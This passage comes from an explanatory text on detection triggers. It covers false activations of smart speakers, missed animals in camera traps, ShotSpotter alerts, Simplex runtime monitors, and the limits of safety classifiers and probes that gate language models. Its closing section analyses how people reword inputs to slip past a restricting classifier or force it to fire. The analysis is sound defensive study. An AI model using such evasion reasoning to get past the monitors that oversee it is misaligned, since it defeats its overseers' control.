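The risk of accidental activation also differs between silence and conversation. Schönherr and colleagues played their speakers about six hours of environmental noise without speech or music, and none of them activated. An hourly rate of accidental activations therefore means little without a measure of how much talking there was in that hour.

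### 134 hours of television

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, placed seven smart speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, more than a million words. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and they examined network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, the users' online logs. They used subtitles to exclude cases where a character had said the wake word.

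In the American runs, a speaker with Microsoft's assistant Cortana had the most false activations, with 54. A second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod had 51. In its summary, the team converts these counts to roughly 0.4 per hour, but it counts every passage that triggered a speaker in either run and divides by the length of only one. Some passages may have triggered the Cortana speaker in just one run, so it averaged between 27 and 54 false activations per run, or 0.2 to 0.4 an hour. The lower figure is probably closer, since most false activations did not recur reliably. At that rate, a household with four hours of television dialogue a day would have about one false activation a day.

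The paper's highest rate, 0.95 activations per hour, is for an Echo Dot set to "Echo", which activated about ten times during 11 hours of *Riverdale*. Early press reports, including one with a headline about up to 19 accidental recordings a day, used preliminary results that Dubois and colleagues later replaced after improving their analysis. Tech Brew's *Study Shows Frequency of Accidental Smart Speakers Activations* (2020), for example, describes a test with 125 hours of television.

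Most activations were short. Half of the HomePod's activations lasted at least 4 seconds, and a tenth lasted at least 10. At the shows' average speed of 131 words a minute, 10 seconds is about 22 words, enough to mention a diagnosis or a salary. The researchers treated the longest activations, which lasted up to 43 seconds, as outliers because each happened in only one run. That makes sense when describing typical behaviour, but such rare, long recordings could do the most harm to privacy.

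### Why the same words fire only sometimes

Dubois and colleagues replayed the passages that had caused false activations ten more times on most devices. Most passages activated the speaker in fewer than a quarter of all runs. But about 21% of the Google speaker's false activations and 18% of the HomePod's occurred in more than three quarters of the runs.

The likely reason is that many of these sounds score close to the threshold. Each playback passes through a loudspeaker, the air and a microphone, which add slightly different noise each time, so the same words can score above or below the threshold.

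The two original runs therefore missed many passages that could activate a speaker. If a passage has a 10% chance of activating it each time, the chance of at least one activation in two runs is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so the team missed about four such passages for every one it found. Nobody could therefore give users a complete list of phrases to avoid.

The crime drama *Narcos* caused the most false activations per word, many of them during Spanish dialogue. The researchers also found false activations when actors spoke quietly or with a heavy accent. They suggest that people who speak unclear or accented English, or who sit far from the device, may have a higher risk of being recorded accidentally.

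The shows also provided a small test of how smart speakers respond to real wake words. Characters said "computer" 60 times, but this activated a speaker only 12 times. Viewers would have wanted the speakers to stay off, since no character was talking to an Echo, but the usual measure would count this as a miss rate of 80%. Dubois and colleagues suspect that manufacturers try to detect when someone uses the word in another context, which is harder than recognising the word. In the other study, newscasts contained the word "Amazon" 62 times, 13 of them about fires in the rainforest and the rest about the company.

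### Eleven speakers from eight makers

Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber and attached light sensors to the devices' indicator lights. They played 24 hours each of five television series, four newscasts and four speech recognition datasets. They played everything twice, then replayed each suspected trigger ten times to confirm that it could activate the speaker again. Two reviewers then excluded cases in which someone had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

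These are the results for the seven speakers that listened for English wake words, over 312 hours of recordings.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Hours of recordings per trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 1.6 |
| Alexa | 99 | 3.2 |
| Computer | 77 | 4.1 |
| Amazon | 57 | 5.5 |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 | 20 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 39 |

The two studies agree about Cortana but not about the HomePod. Dubois and colleagues found the HomePod to be among the worst devices, with 51 false activations in 134 hours of material. Schönherr and colleagues found it to be the best of these seven, with 8 in 312 hours, so its hourly rate was about fifteen times higher in the Dubois study.

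The confirmation step explains part of the difference, because Schönherr and colleagues discarded passages that never activated the speaker again. But a sound that activates the speaker one time in ten has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten replays, so this step should have removed only about a third of such sounds. Different recordings, volumes and software versions may explain the rest. Neither figure is a fixed property of the product, and both describe software from 2019 and 2020.

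The choice of wake word also affects how often a speaker activates by mistake. Schönherr and colleagues recommend two-word wake phrases, since adding "Hey" takes users almost no effort and makes a chance match less likely. The best word also depends on the language. In the same episodes of *Modern Family*, the speaker set to "Computer" activated by mistake nine times in English and once in German. However, German weather forecasts often contain "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), which resembles "Amazon", and the Chinese word for "big brother", *dàgē*, resembles "Echo".

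### Predicting accidental triggers

Playing recordings finds only the triggers that happen to be in them. To search more systematically, Schönherr and colleagues played 50,000 English words to the speakers in ten synthetic voices, which produced 826 triggers. They then looked for a formula that could predict such words from their pronunciation. Its basic form, with the weights that fitted best, is

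distance = (1.46·S + 1.30·D + 0.24·I) / N,

where S is the number of sounds the word replaces in the wake word, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of sounds in the wake word. "Alexa" has six sounds. "Election" replaces two of them and adds one, so its distance is (2 × 1.46 + 0.24) / 6, or 0.53. If it left out a sound instead of adding one, the distance would be 0.70. The full version also takes account of which sounds change, because replacing one vowel with another matters less than replacing it with a consonant.

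The low weight for added sounds suggests that detectors largely ignore extra sounds as long as the wake word's sounds are present. This makes sense for a device that has to detect its wake word in continuous speech, but it also lets longer phrases trigger the device.

The researchers tested each version of the formula on a wake word they had not used to fit it. Of the 100 words closest to "Computer", 32 activated the speaker. They also applied the formula to transcripts of real dinner parties and found phrases such as "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri". A manufacturer could use this method to compare wake words before choosing one, although it would miss many triggers. The researchers had to set aside 571 of the 826 triggers because no choice of weights ranked them among the 500 words closest to the wake word.

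### What the cloud had already received

For most wake words, roughly half of the accidental triggers that Schönherr and colleagues found also passed the check in the cloud. Microsoft's check wrongly accepted only 8 of the 197 Cortana triggers. These figures are approximate because the researchers inferred them mainly from the devices' indicator lights, counting a trigger as accepted by the cloud if the light stayed on for more than two seconds.

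The cloud check, like any second stage, receives only the harder cases, so its pass rate of one half is not as poor as it looks for a system with far more computing power than a speaker.

When Amazon's cloud rejected a sound, the Echo stopped streaming within one or two seconds. By then it had uploaded at least one or two seconds of audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. When the cloud wrongly accepted the sound, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more. The *Game of Thrones* line "We like some privacy" triggered the Echo, and the cloud rejected it only after receiving at least part of it.

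A check in the cloud can reject an accidental trigger only after the speaker has uploaded some audio, so 100 accidental triggers send 100 recordings out of the home with or without the check. If a rejected trigger uploads 1.5 seconds of audio and an accepted one uploads 10 seconds, the speakers upload 1,000 seconds without a check. A check that rejects half of the triggers reduces this to 575 seconds, so wrong responses fall by 50% and audio by 42%. With a check as good as Microsoft's, wrong responses fall by 96% and audio by about 82%.

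Rejected recordings were not necessarily deleted either. In 2020, Amazon and Google listed these false activations in the user's history, where people could find and delete them. Apple users could not access their recordings but could ask the company to delete them all.

A check in the cloud can even increase the amount of private audio that leaves the home. The Xiaomi speaker appeared to upload sounds that nearly matched the wake word, without turning on its light, so that the server could overrule the speaker and accept them. Users would have to repeat the wake word less often, but audio can then leave the home when the trigger on the device has not fired.

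### Moving the second check into the home

Both teams recommended moving more of the checking into the speaker. The next table shows why, again for 100 accidental triggers.

| Second check | Recordings that leave the home | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| In the cloud, rejects 50% | 100 | 50 |
| The same check on the device | 50 | 50 |
| A weaker check on the device, rejects 30%, then the cloud check | 70 | 35 to 50 |

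The first two arrangements send the same number of recordings, though the second cuts half of them short. The last row has 35 wrong responses if the two checks err independently and 50 if the weaker check also accepts every sound that the cloud check wrongly accepts. A cloud check prevents no uploads, however accurate it is, so even a device that rejects 30% of false activations prevents more.

A check on the device needs memory and processing power, and like any additional stage, it will reject some real requests. It also can't compare sounds from many homes, which is how Amazon detects a wake word on live television. That comparison could stay in the cloud, after the device has removed as many false activations as it can.

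As a compromise, Schönherr and colleagues propose that the smart speaker transcribe speech on the device and, if it finds a command or question, upload only the short wake-word segment for a second check. It would upload the rest once both checks agreed. The company would still receive some accidental audio, but rarely more than a word or two.

Apple has since gone further. In its account of the system for iOS 17, recent devices that can recognise speech themselves run every stage of the voice trigger, including a last check that analyses the whole request. This check uses three kinds of evidence:

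- One test examines the alternative transcriptions that the speech recogniser considered. A clear request usually has few plausible alternatives, while background talk has many.
- Another test uses only the sound. Speech recognisers learn from many recordings that contain the wake word and can therefore "hallucinate" it, and this test doesn't share that weakness.
- A third test reads the transcript and estimates whether the person was addressing Siri or only mentioning it.

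The last check can more easily tell "Siri, set a timer" from "seriously, let's go" once it has the whole sentence. Because it runs on the device, it can wait for the rest of the sentence without sending any audio out of the home, whereas a check in the cloud would have to collect more of a possibly private conversation.

Apple's account does not give error rates for the new system, so it is unclear how much accidental recording has fallen. Apple made the task harder at the same time by accepting "Siri" without "Hey", which gives the detector less sound. Older devices that cannot recognise speech themselves don't get the full benefit.

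More recent data suggest that accidental activations remain common. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) uses 3,667 labelled interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which 1,309 (36%) were unintentional. That share depends on how the interactions entered the dataset, and without the number of hours the assistant was listening, we can't convert it into an hourly rate to update those from 2020.

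The paper proposes a filter that stores its patterns on the device and learns from what users do after an activation. When the filter classifies an activation as unintentional, it suppresses the result without telling the user. This adds less than 60 milliseconds of delay. But the filter runs after speech recognition, so if recognition takes place in the cloud, the audio has already been uploaded by the time the filter blocks the response. Without a response, the user may not notice that anything happened.

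### The Apple and Google lawsuits

In the summer of 2019, journalists reported that people working for the manufacturers were listening to voice assistant recordings to transcribe and label them. Many companies paused the practice. Users sued Apple and Google that year, and both cases were settled before trial.

Users claimed that Apple's Siri had recorded their conversations when they had neither said "Hey, Siri" nor pressed a button, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). The court gave the $95 million settlement final approval in autumn 2025. The users' lawyers had estimated that losing at trial might have cost Apple about $1.5 billion (Fortune, 2025). iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* puts the final payments at about $8 per device, for up to five devices, instead of the $20 first expected.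 More people probably filed claims than the 3% to 5% of eligible users that the court documents predicted.

Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle users' allegations that devices with Google Assistant had recorded them when nobody had said "Hey Google", and that Google had sent such recordings to outside contractors without authorisation. Google denies wrongdoing. The agreement covers people whom Google Assistant recorded because of a "False Accept" between May 2016 and March 2026, according to the *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that a judge approved the agreement on 13 October 2026, after about 1.49 million people had filed claims. Payments could not begin until the court entered its judgment.

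Neither settlement establishes how often the devices recorded people by accident. But both cases concerned what happened to the audio, which doesn't depend on whether the assistant answered, or answered correctly. A company whose cloud servers reject almost every false activation can still face such a claim, because it has already received the recordings.

The Google settlement is also expected to pay device buyers more than people recorded by accident, about $18 to $56 each compared with $2 to $10. In 2022, the court allowed only the buyers to proceed as a class, on claims of breach of contract and unfair competition. People recorded by accident may never find out, especially visitors, who can't see the owner's history and never agreed to the device's privacy policy.

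## Sensor thresholds that start cameras, police responses or a backup controller

If a wildlife camera fails to start when a badger walks past, the biologist who collects the memory card weeks later finds no sign of the miss. With a smart speaker, the user notices a missed wake word and repeats it.

Biologists leave cameras in forests and tunnels to find out which animals live there and how many. Each camera's permitting trigger is a heat sensor, which lets it take pictures only when something warm moves in front of it.

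### How body heat starts a camera

Findlay, Briers and White (2020), in *Component processes of detection probability in camera-trap studies*, describe how the sensor works. A lens focuses infrared radiation from the surroundings onto a detector that responds to rapid changes. An animal walking past a cooler background causes such a change, and the camera starts if the change is large enough.

Published figures differ on how much warmer than the background an animal has to be to trigger the sensor. Findlay and colleagues cite about 2.7°C, while *Distance and size matters*, a comparison of six cameras, cites 4 to 5°C. The sensor works best in cold air and may fail on a hot day, when fur and ground have similar temperatures. Large animals are easier to detect because they give off more heat.

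Wet fur also hides an animal from a heat sensor. Findlay and colleagues took thermal images of captive otters as they left the water and fitted a curve to the temperatures. The curve predicted that an otter would need 32 seconds on land before it was 3°C warmer than the ground. A riverbank camera set up to record otters may therefore miss them.

Even if the sensor fires, the animal may have left before the camera takes its picture. For an animal that passes the camera,

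P(recorded) = P(sensor fires) × P(animal still in view, given that the sensor fired).

Findlay and colleagues compared sensor-triggered cameras with continuous closed-circuit video of foxes, badgers and otters. The sensor fired less often for distant animals, but they were more likely to be in view when the camera started. Faster animals were less likely to fire the sensor and less likely to be in view. The sensor often missed animals passing only a metre away, and these misses lost more than 20% of the data for every species.

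### What the cameras missed

In *A comparison of camera trap and permanent recording video camera efficiency*, Jumeau, Petrod and Handrich (2017) recorded continuous video beside six infrared cameras in three wildlife tunnels under a French highway. Over 64 nights, the video showed 225 visits by small mammals such as mice and voles, and the infrared cameras missed 98 (43.6%). They also missed 2 of 12 visits by larger animals such as foxes and hares, though 12 visits are too few for a reliable rate. Visits of three seconds or less were much harder to detect than longer ones.

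These misses distort comparisons as well as totals. In the camera data, small mammals outnumbered larger ones by about 13 to 1, but on video the ratio was 19 to 1. The cameras were also better at detecting animals that turned back at the entrance than animals that went in, so their data would understate a tunnel's usefulness.

An animal's speed strongly affects whether a camera trap records it. *Optimising Camera Traps for Monitoring Small Mammals* reports a test with captive animals in which one type of camera recorded 15% of all its encounters with stoats, but 80% of those in which the stoat was not running.

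Cameras that pass a test at installation may still miss many animals. Kays, Hody and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical evaluation of the spatial scale and detection process*, set up 56 cameras ten metres apart in a North Carolina forest and checked that every one fired when a person walked past at ten metres. They then reconstructed animals' routes from the times and places of the pictures. Depending on the species, the cameras failed to record between 14% and 71% of the animals that passed them. These rates are less certain than those from video because the researchers had to infer where each animal walked between pictures.

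Misses can also bias population estimates. Focardi, Maglia and colleagues (2026), in *Short-distance detectability in camera trap surveys*, surrounded test cameras with three others each and recorded wild boar near Rome. On average, a test camera detected 60% of the boar known to be within six metres, and it missed nearly all of those closer than two metres. Standard survey methods assume that a camera detects every animal right in front of it. They convert the detection probability P within a distance w into an effective radius:

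r = w · √P

Under the standard assumption, the survey gave a P of 88% and a radius of 5.63 metres. The measured P of 60% reduces the radius to 4.65 metres. The same number of pictures then comes from a smaller area, so the estimated density rises from 46 to 56 boar per square kilometre. The standard method had underestimated the population by 17%.

The true error may be larger, because the three control cameras also relied on triggers, and a boar that started none of the four cameras would not appear in the data. Focardi and colleagues estimated a 2.5% risk that all three controls missed an animal, but similar sensors are likely to miss the same fast animals.

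Better cameras help in some conditions. Focardi and colleagues found no significant difference between three camera models in recording boar. *Fox on the Run* (McHenry, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between models in open country in Scotland, where cheaper cameras failed to detect fast-moving predators.

It is less clear how weather conditions other than air temperature affect misses. *Limitations of recreational camera traps for wildlife management and conservation research* compared triggered cameras with cameras that took pictures at regular intervals, and found that the triggered ones missed up to 68% of confirmed animal activity. The researchers tried to identify the causes, but cameras broke down and they had trouble matching the pictures to weather records.

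Bad weather increases false positives from motion triggers. *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* describes a system that uses an image classifier to detect pumas in pictures from motion-triggered cameras. The cameras fired about 100 times on a calm night and about 1,000 times on a windy, rainy or snowy one. The classifier rejected nearly all of the false triggers, leaving 98 false puma detections in 12,436 firings.

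### Empty pictures

In the French tunnels, the cameras produced 64 sequences of empty pictures. Video showed that animals had triggered 54 of them but had left or were out of view when the camera took its pictures. Biologists often delete empty pictures on the assumption that wind or sunlight triggered the camera, but deleting these 54 sequences would have removed evidence of real visits.

Kays and colleagues found a similar pattern outdoors. Of 211 pictures without an animal, 57% were taken within five minutes of an animal picture elsewhere on the grid, although such periods made up only 5% of the month. On a stormy night at the puma site, by contrast, most empty pictures were probably false positives. So you can't tell from an empty picture whether the trigger made a mistake.

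Continuous video can show what infrared cameras miss, but it is expensive. Jumeau and colleagues paid about €59,000 for a system with 16 video cameras, compared with €15,000 for 20 infrared cameras. They recorded 9,234 hours of video, which would take about 1,850 hours to watch at five times normal speed. They tried motion-detection software, but at a sensitivity that caught every animal, it would have recorded almost constantly. They therefore recommend infrared cameras for routine use, with occasional video to measure what those cameras miss.

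### From a loud noise to a police response

Police face a similar problem when they reach the scene of a suspected shooting and find nothing. ShotSpotter, a system sold by the company SoundThinking, uses microphones across a city to detect gunfire. An algorithm flags noises that resemble shots and locates them from the times and angles at which the sound reached different microphones. The flag is an escalating trigger, since it leads a company employee to listen to the recording and decide whether to alert the police.

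In Chicago, a police analyst passed the alert to the city's emergency centre, which sent officers with the same priority as a gun crime in progress. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined all 50,176 alerts that led to a police response between January 2020 and May 2021, about 97 a day.

| Recorded outcome | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
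|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Another crime | 948 | 1.9% |
| No crime | 36,326 | 72.4% |
| No outcome on record | 8,346 | 16.6% |

If we leave out the alerts with no outcome on record, the share with evidence of a gun-related crime rises to 10.9%.

Chicago's three-year contract cost $33 million. Assuming even spending over the term, the city paid about $310 per alert and $3,400 per alert with evidence of a gun-related crime, not counting police time. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that the available data did not clearly show the system's value to the police, and that poor records might make a well-informed judgement impossible.

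### Why "no evidence found" is not a false alarm

Critics cite the review to argue that about 90% of alerts were false. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* replies that officers often find nothing after real gunfire. The shooter may have picked up the shell casings, witnesses may have left or refused to talk, and officers may arrive late or have little time to search. The company also argues that the recording is evidence of a shot.

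A simple formula shows how little the 10.9% reveals about false alarms. Let g be the share of alerts that follow real gunfire and e the chance that officers find evidence when there was a shot. If false alarms never produce such evidence, then

share of alerts with evidence = g × e.

| Share of alerts that follow real gunfire (g) | Chance of finding evidence after a shot (e) | Share of alerts with evidence |
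|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 11% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 22% | 10.9% |
| 10.9% | 100% | 10.9% |

The review's figures fit all three rows. Choosing between them would require measuring e separately, for example by checking how often officers find evidence where video or a reliable witness confirms gunfire.

The formula depends on the doubtful assumption that a gun-related record means someone fired a shot. More than 1,000 of the 4,556 gun-related records were for unlawful use or possession of a firearm, and officers can find an illegal gun on someone near a false alarm.

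SoundThinking reports a false-positive rate of 0.5% across all its customers over four years, based on an analysis by Edgeworth Analytics. This appears to be the share of alerts that were wrong, which would mean a precision of 99.5%. The company doesn't explain how the analysts identified the wrong alerts. If they relied on complaints from police, they would have missed most errors, because an officer who finds an empty street can't tell whether the sound was a firework or a gunshot from someone who has left. SoundThinking also points out that Chicago's police had not indicated a continuing problem with false positives, but this is weak evidence for the same reason.

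The company's stronger argument doesn't depend on the false-positive rate. By its own analysis, ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. If the alerts got an ambulance to even a few of them in time, many wasted trips might be worthwhile. But the company doesn't say how many survived because of the system.

Misses are even harder to count than false positives. The Chicago review covers only alerts, so it contains no record of shots the system failed to detect. It cites a 2016 finding by the economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call reporting gunfire, which suggests that calls would be a poor check on the microphones. That figure depends on the system's accuracy, though, because Carr and Doleac used ShotSpotter data to count gunfire.

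### Effects on policing and crime

Officers reported stopping 1,740 people in connection with 1,056 of the alerts. They patted someone down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The true number of stops was higher, because officers filed some under a different event number.

Alerts also influenced stops that no alert had prompted. The Inspector General's staff read 72 reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert by number. In ten, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area as a reason for stopping someone or for how they carried out the stop. One officer cited it when patting down a man who had sworn at the police and had something heavy in his pocket, but found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest.

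The sample is too small to show how common this was, but it points to a harm that error rates don't measure. If fireworks regularly cause false alerts in a neighbourhood, officers may treat everyone there with more suspicion, even on days without an alert. If they then search people more often, they may find more illegal guns, which can seem to confirm the alerts.

The review cites a 2020 study of St. Louis by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn, which found no significant reduction in crime attributable to the system. After the city installed the microphones, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%, while 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30%. In 2021, Mitchell Doucette and colleagues compared 68 large metropolitan counties between 1999 and 2016 and found that the system had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. A county can be much larger than the area the microphones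 cover, so that study could have missed a local benefit.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Heat and loud noises are only indirect evidence of an animal or a shooter. In some machines, a trigger can directly measure the quantities that determine safety, and engineers can then prove that the trigger is enough to keep the machine safe.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described such an arrangement, called Simplex, in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis from Sha's department, summarises Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

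Sha's later paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works but can't prove it for a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items. A simple check then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

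The monitor often can't quickly check whether a command to an aircraft is the best one, so it can instead check whether the aircraft would still be in a state from which a simpler controller could keep it stable. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated normal control software and a secondary controller that uses methods from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary controller can handle.

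*Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a related design for self-driving cars, defines two regions. The safe region contains states in which nothing bad, such as a collision, has happened. The smaller recovery region contains the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. A car one metre from a wall at high speed is still in the safe region but has left the recovery region, because no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the backup at the boundary of the recovery region.

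In practice, the trigger has to act slightly earlier because the state changes between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to shrink the allowed region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

In Simplex, the monitor is a restricting trigger and the backup controller is the fallback. The monitor only has to check whether the backup could still take over if the complex controller did the worst thing possible, so it doesn't have to determine whether the complex controller is working properly.

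### Stopping before a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving straight towards a wall. An unverified controller sets its speed, and the backup controller only brakes. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the guaranteed braking deceleration. The reaction time t is the longest time from one check until the brakes take effect, if the monitor triggers the backup at the next check.

A vehicle that brakes from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Before the brakes take effect, it travels another v·t. If its speed stays constant during that time, the monitor should hand over when

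d ≤ v²/(2a) + v·t.

But the controller might accelerate before the brakes take effect. If its greatest possible acceleration is A, the vehicle covers v·t + ½·A·t² during the reaction time and reaches a speed of v + A·t. The monitor should therefore hand over when

d ≤ v·t + ½·A·t² + (v + A·t)²/(2a).

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) has a reaction time of half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s². The simple rule gives a stopping distance of 50 metres, 10 during the reaction time and 40 under braking. If the vehicle accelerates at its maximum of 2 m/s² during the reaction time, it covers 10.25 metres before the brakes take effect and needs another 44.1 metres to stop from 21 metres per second, a total of 54.35 metres.

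The next table also gives the distances for a wet road that halves the deceleration.

| Speed | Handover distance at constant speed | With allowance for acceleration | With allowance, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 17.4 m | 29.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 54.4 m | 98.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 111.4 m | 207.5 m |

To prove that the rule works, suppose a check finds that d is above the limit, so the controller keeps running. Even if the controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check and while the brakes respond, the vehicle still has enough room to stop. If the next check finds that d has reached the limit, the monitor hands over and the vehicle stops before the wall. A vehicle that starts far enough away therefore can't hit the wall, even if its controller is broken or malicious.

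The guarantee causes unnecessary handovers. A good controller might have braked by itself at 52 metres, but the guarantee can't depend on that. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the complex controller's freedom depends on how closely engineers can calculate the recovery region. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small region, the backup takes over often.

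### What the proof depends on

The monitor must be able to measure the state. If its sensor can overstate the distance by up to two metres, engineers can add two metres to the limit. But if fog can make the sensor report an empty road, no fixed allowance is enough. The Boeing 737 MAX's anti-stall software had a similar problem when it acted on faulty sensor data.

The engineers also have to know how the state can change. If they assume a dry road and the road is wet, a vehicle at 20 metres per second that hands over at 54.35 metres could hit the wall at about 15 metres per second, even though the monitor and backup worked as designed. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical damage can have a similar effect by changing how a machine responds, so a backup designed for the undamaged machine may no longer work. They propose a version of Simplex for software and physical failures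 that happen together.

If the system always assumed the worst road conditions, it would be safe, but the backup would take over at nearly twice the distance. Jäger and colleagues instead have a mobile robot calculate its recovery region from current conditions as it runs, and choose between several verified backups. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and also when its main controller had learned by imitation.

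Finally, the backup has to work, which engineers prove in advance in the original design. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs, so the backup can itself be a neural network or another controller that is hard to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an overview of such methods, explains that the system can do this by keeping the most recent safe path it has calculated, which it can return to at any time. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' tests, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

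All of this assumes that the monitor runs properly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module execute correctly. Sha adds that they must run on time and that faults in the complex software must not corrupt them. For example, a monitor that shares a processor with the complex controller could fail if the controller uses up all the computing time.

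### Do these conditions hold for language?

A classifier in front of a language model meets the timing condition more easily than a monitor in a car. The system can hold back each piece of text until the classifier has checked it, but a car keeps moving while its monitor runs.

The state is much harder to measure. A trigger can read every word of a conversation, but the danger also depends on things outside it, such as who is asking, what they already know and what they have asked elsewhere. The trigger can estimate these things, but designers can't add a safety margin to cover the error because they don't know how large it can be.

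The equivalent of A, the most that things can get worse before the next check, is also unknown. The length of a text is a poor guide to its harm, because one sentence might supply the missing step in a dangerous procedure and ten pages on the same subject might contain nothing that isn't in a textbook. Without a known limit on the harm that the next piece of text can do, designers can't calculate how early the trigger has to fire.

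A refusal meets the condition of a working backup fairly well, because a program that returns a fixed message is easy to verify and the message contains nothing dangerous. But a refusal can't retract output the user has already seen, and it can harm someone who urgently needs medical information. Falling back to a weaker model is less like Simplex, because the backup is then another unverified language model. Its safety depends on capability tests, which can miss some abilities.

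Probes are also poorly isolated, because all their evidence comes from the model they monitor. A separate classifier is better isolated from the model, but it still reads text written by the person it may need to stop.

A trigger on language can therefore have a measured recall, but not a proof like the one for the braking vehicle. A proof is possible when a language model controls something simpler than language. Suppose a model makes payments for a company, and a separate program declines any payment that would bring the day's total above €500. The program can calculate the exact total before and after each payment without interpreting anything the model writes, and declining a payment always keeps the total within the limit.

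Sha describes a medical device with the same structure. After surgery, a patient can press a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but the pump must be safe whatever the patient does. A dose limit can ensure this without anyone having to judge how much pain the patient is in.

Such a proof covers only the quantity that the limit controls. A model with a €500 limit can still send €499 to a fraudster.

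## People who try to make the trigger misfire

People can deliberately cause the kinds of errors that wet fur and television dialogue cause by chance. They may want to stop a trigger from firing when it should, or set it off when it should not fire.

| Role of the trigger | If someone keeps it silent | If someone makes it fire |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting | The device does not start when its owner needs it | The device records or acts when its owner did not ask |
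| Restricting | A dangerous request reaches the gated component | An honest user gets a weaker model or a refusal |
| Escalating | A case skips the second check | The second check wastes time on harmless cases |

As with accidental errors, when firing the trigger restricts the system, preventing it from firing does more serious harm than forcing it to fire. Forced firing is usually a nuisance, but the victim may be a stranger. Fable 5's classifiers also read web pages, so whoever wrote a page could cause someone else's conversation to move to a weaker model.

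With a permitting trigger, forced firing is usually worse, but a burglar wants the motion sensor on a security camera to stay silent.

When a trigger escalates cases to a second check, people who force it to fire can waste computation and use up so much of that check's capacity that dangerous cases go unchecked.

### What it costs to change an input

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes getting past a classifier as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change the input before Jury classifies it, but every change takes money or effort. For example, suppose a school admits children partly by the number of books in their home, because that number predicts success in class. Parents can then buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chance of admission.

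Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, and Contestant wants to pass without paying too much. Contestant therefore changes the input only if

gain from passing > cost of the change.

Suppose a restricting trigger fires on scores above 0.60, passing is worth 1 unit of effort to everyone, and lowering a score by x takes 4x units. Nobody will spend more than 1 unit, so nobody will lower a score by more than 0.25. Anyone who starts at 0.85 or below can therefore pass, which in effect raises the threshold to 0.85.

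The company can compensate by lowering the threshold by 0.25, to 0.35.

| Original score | Threshold at 0.60 | Threshold at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Passes unchanged | Passes unchanged |
| 0.50 | Passes unchanged | Passes after a change that costs 0.6 |
| 0.80 | Passes after a change that costs 0.8 | Blocked, since passing would cost 1.8 |
| 0.90 | Blocked, since passing would cost 1.2 | Blocked, since passing would cost 2.2 |

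If everyone responds in the way that suits them best, the new threshold blocks exactly the requests the company originally wanted to block. But people who score between 0.35 and 0.60 used to pass without effort and now have to reword their requests. Many honest users won't know how to do that, or that they need to, so the trigger will block them.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this cost the social burden and define it as the average minimum cost of passing for people who deserve to pass. They proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, any gain in accuracy over ignoring gaming increases the social burden. The most accurate threshold also imposes the largest burden of any threshold worth considering, so they recommend weighing accuracy against burden and often choosing an intermediate threshold.

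They also showed that the burden can fall mostly on groups already at a disadvantage, and that the gap widens as the institution gets more accurate. With a cybersecurity trigger, a penetration tester's ordinary requests are much closer to the threshold than an accountant's, so a stricter threshold burdens the tester more.

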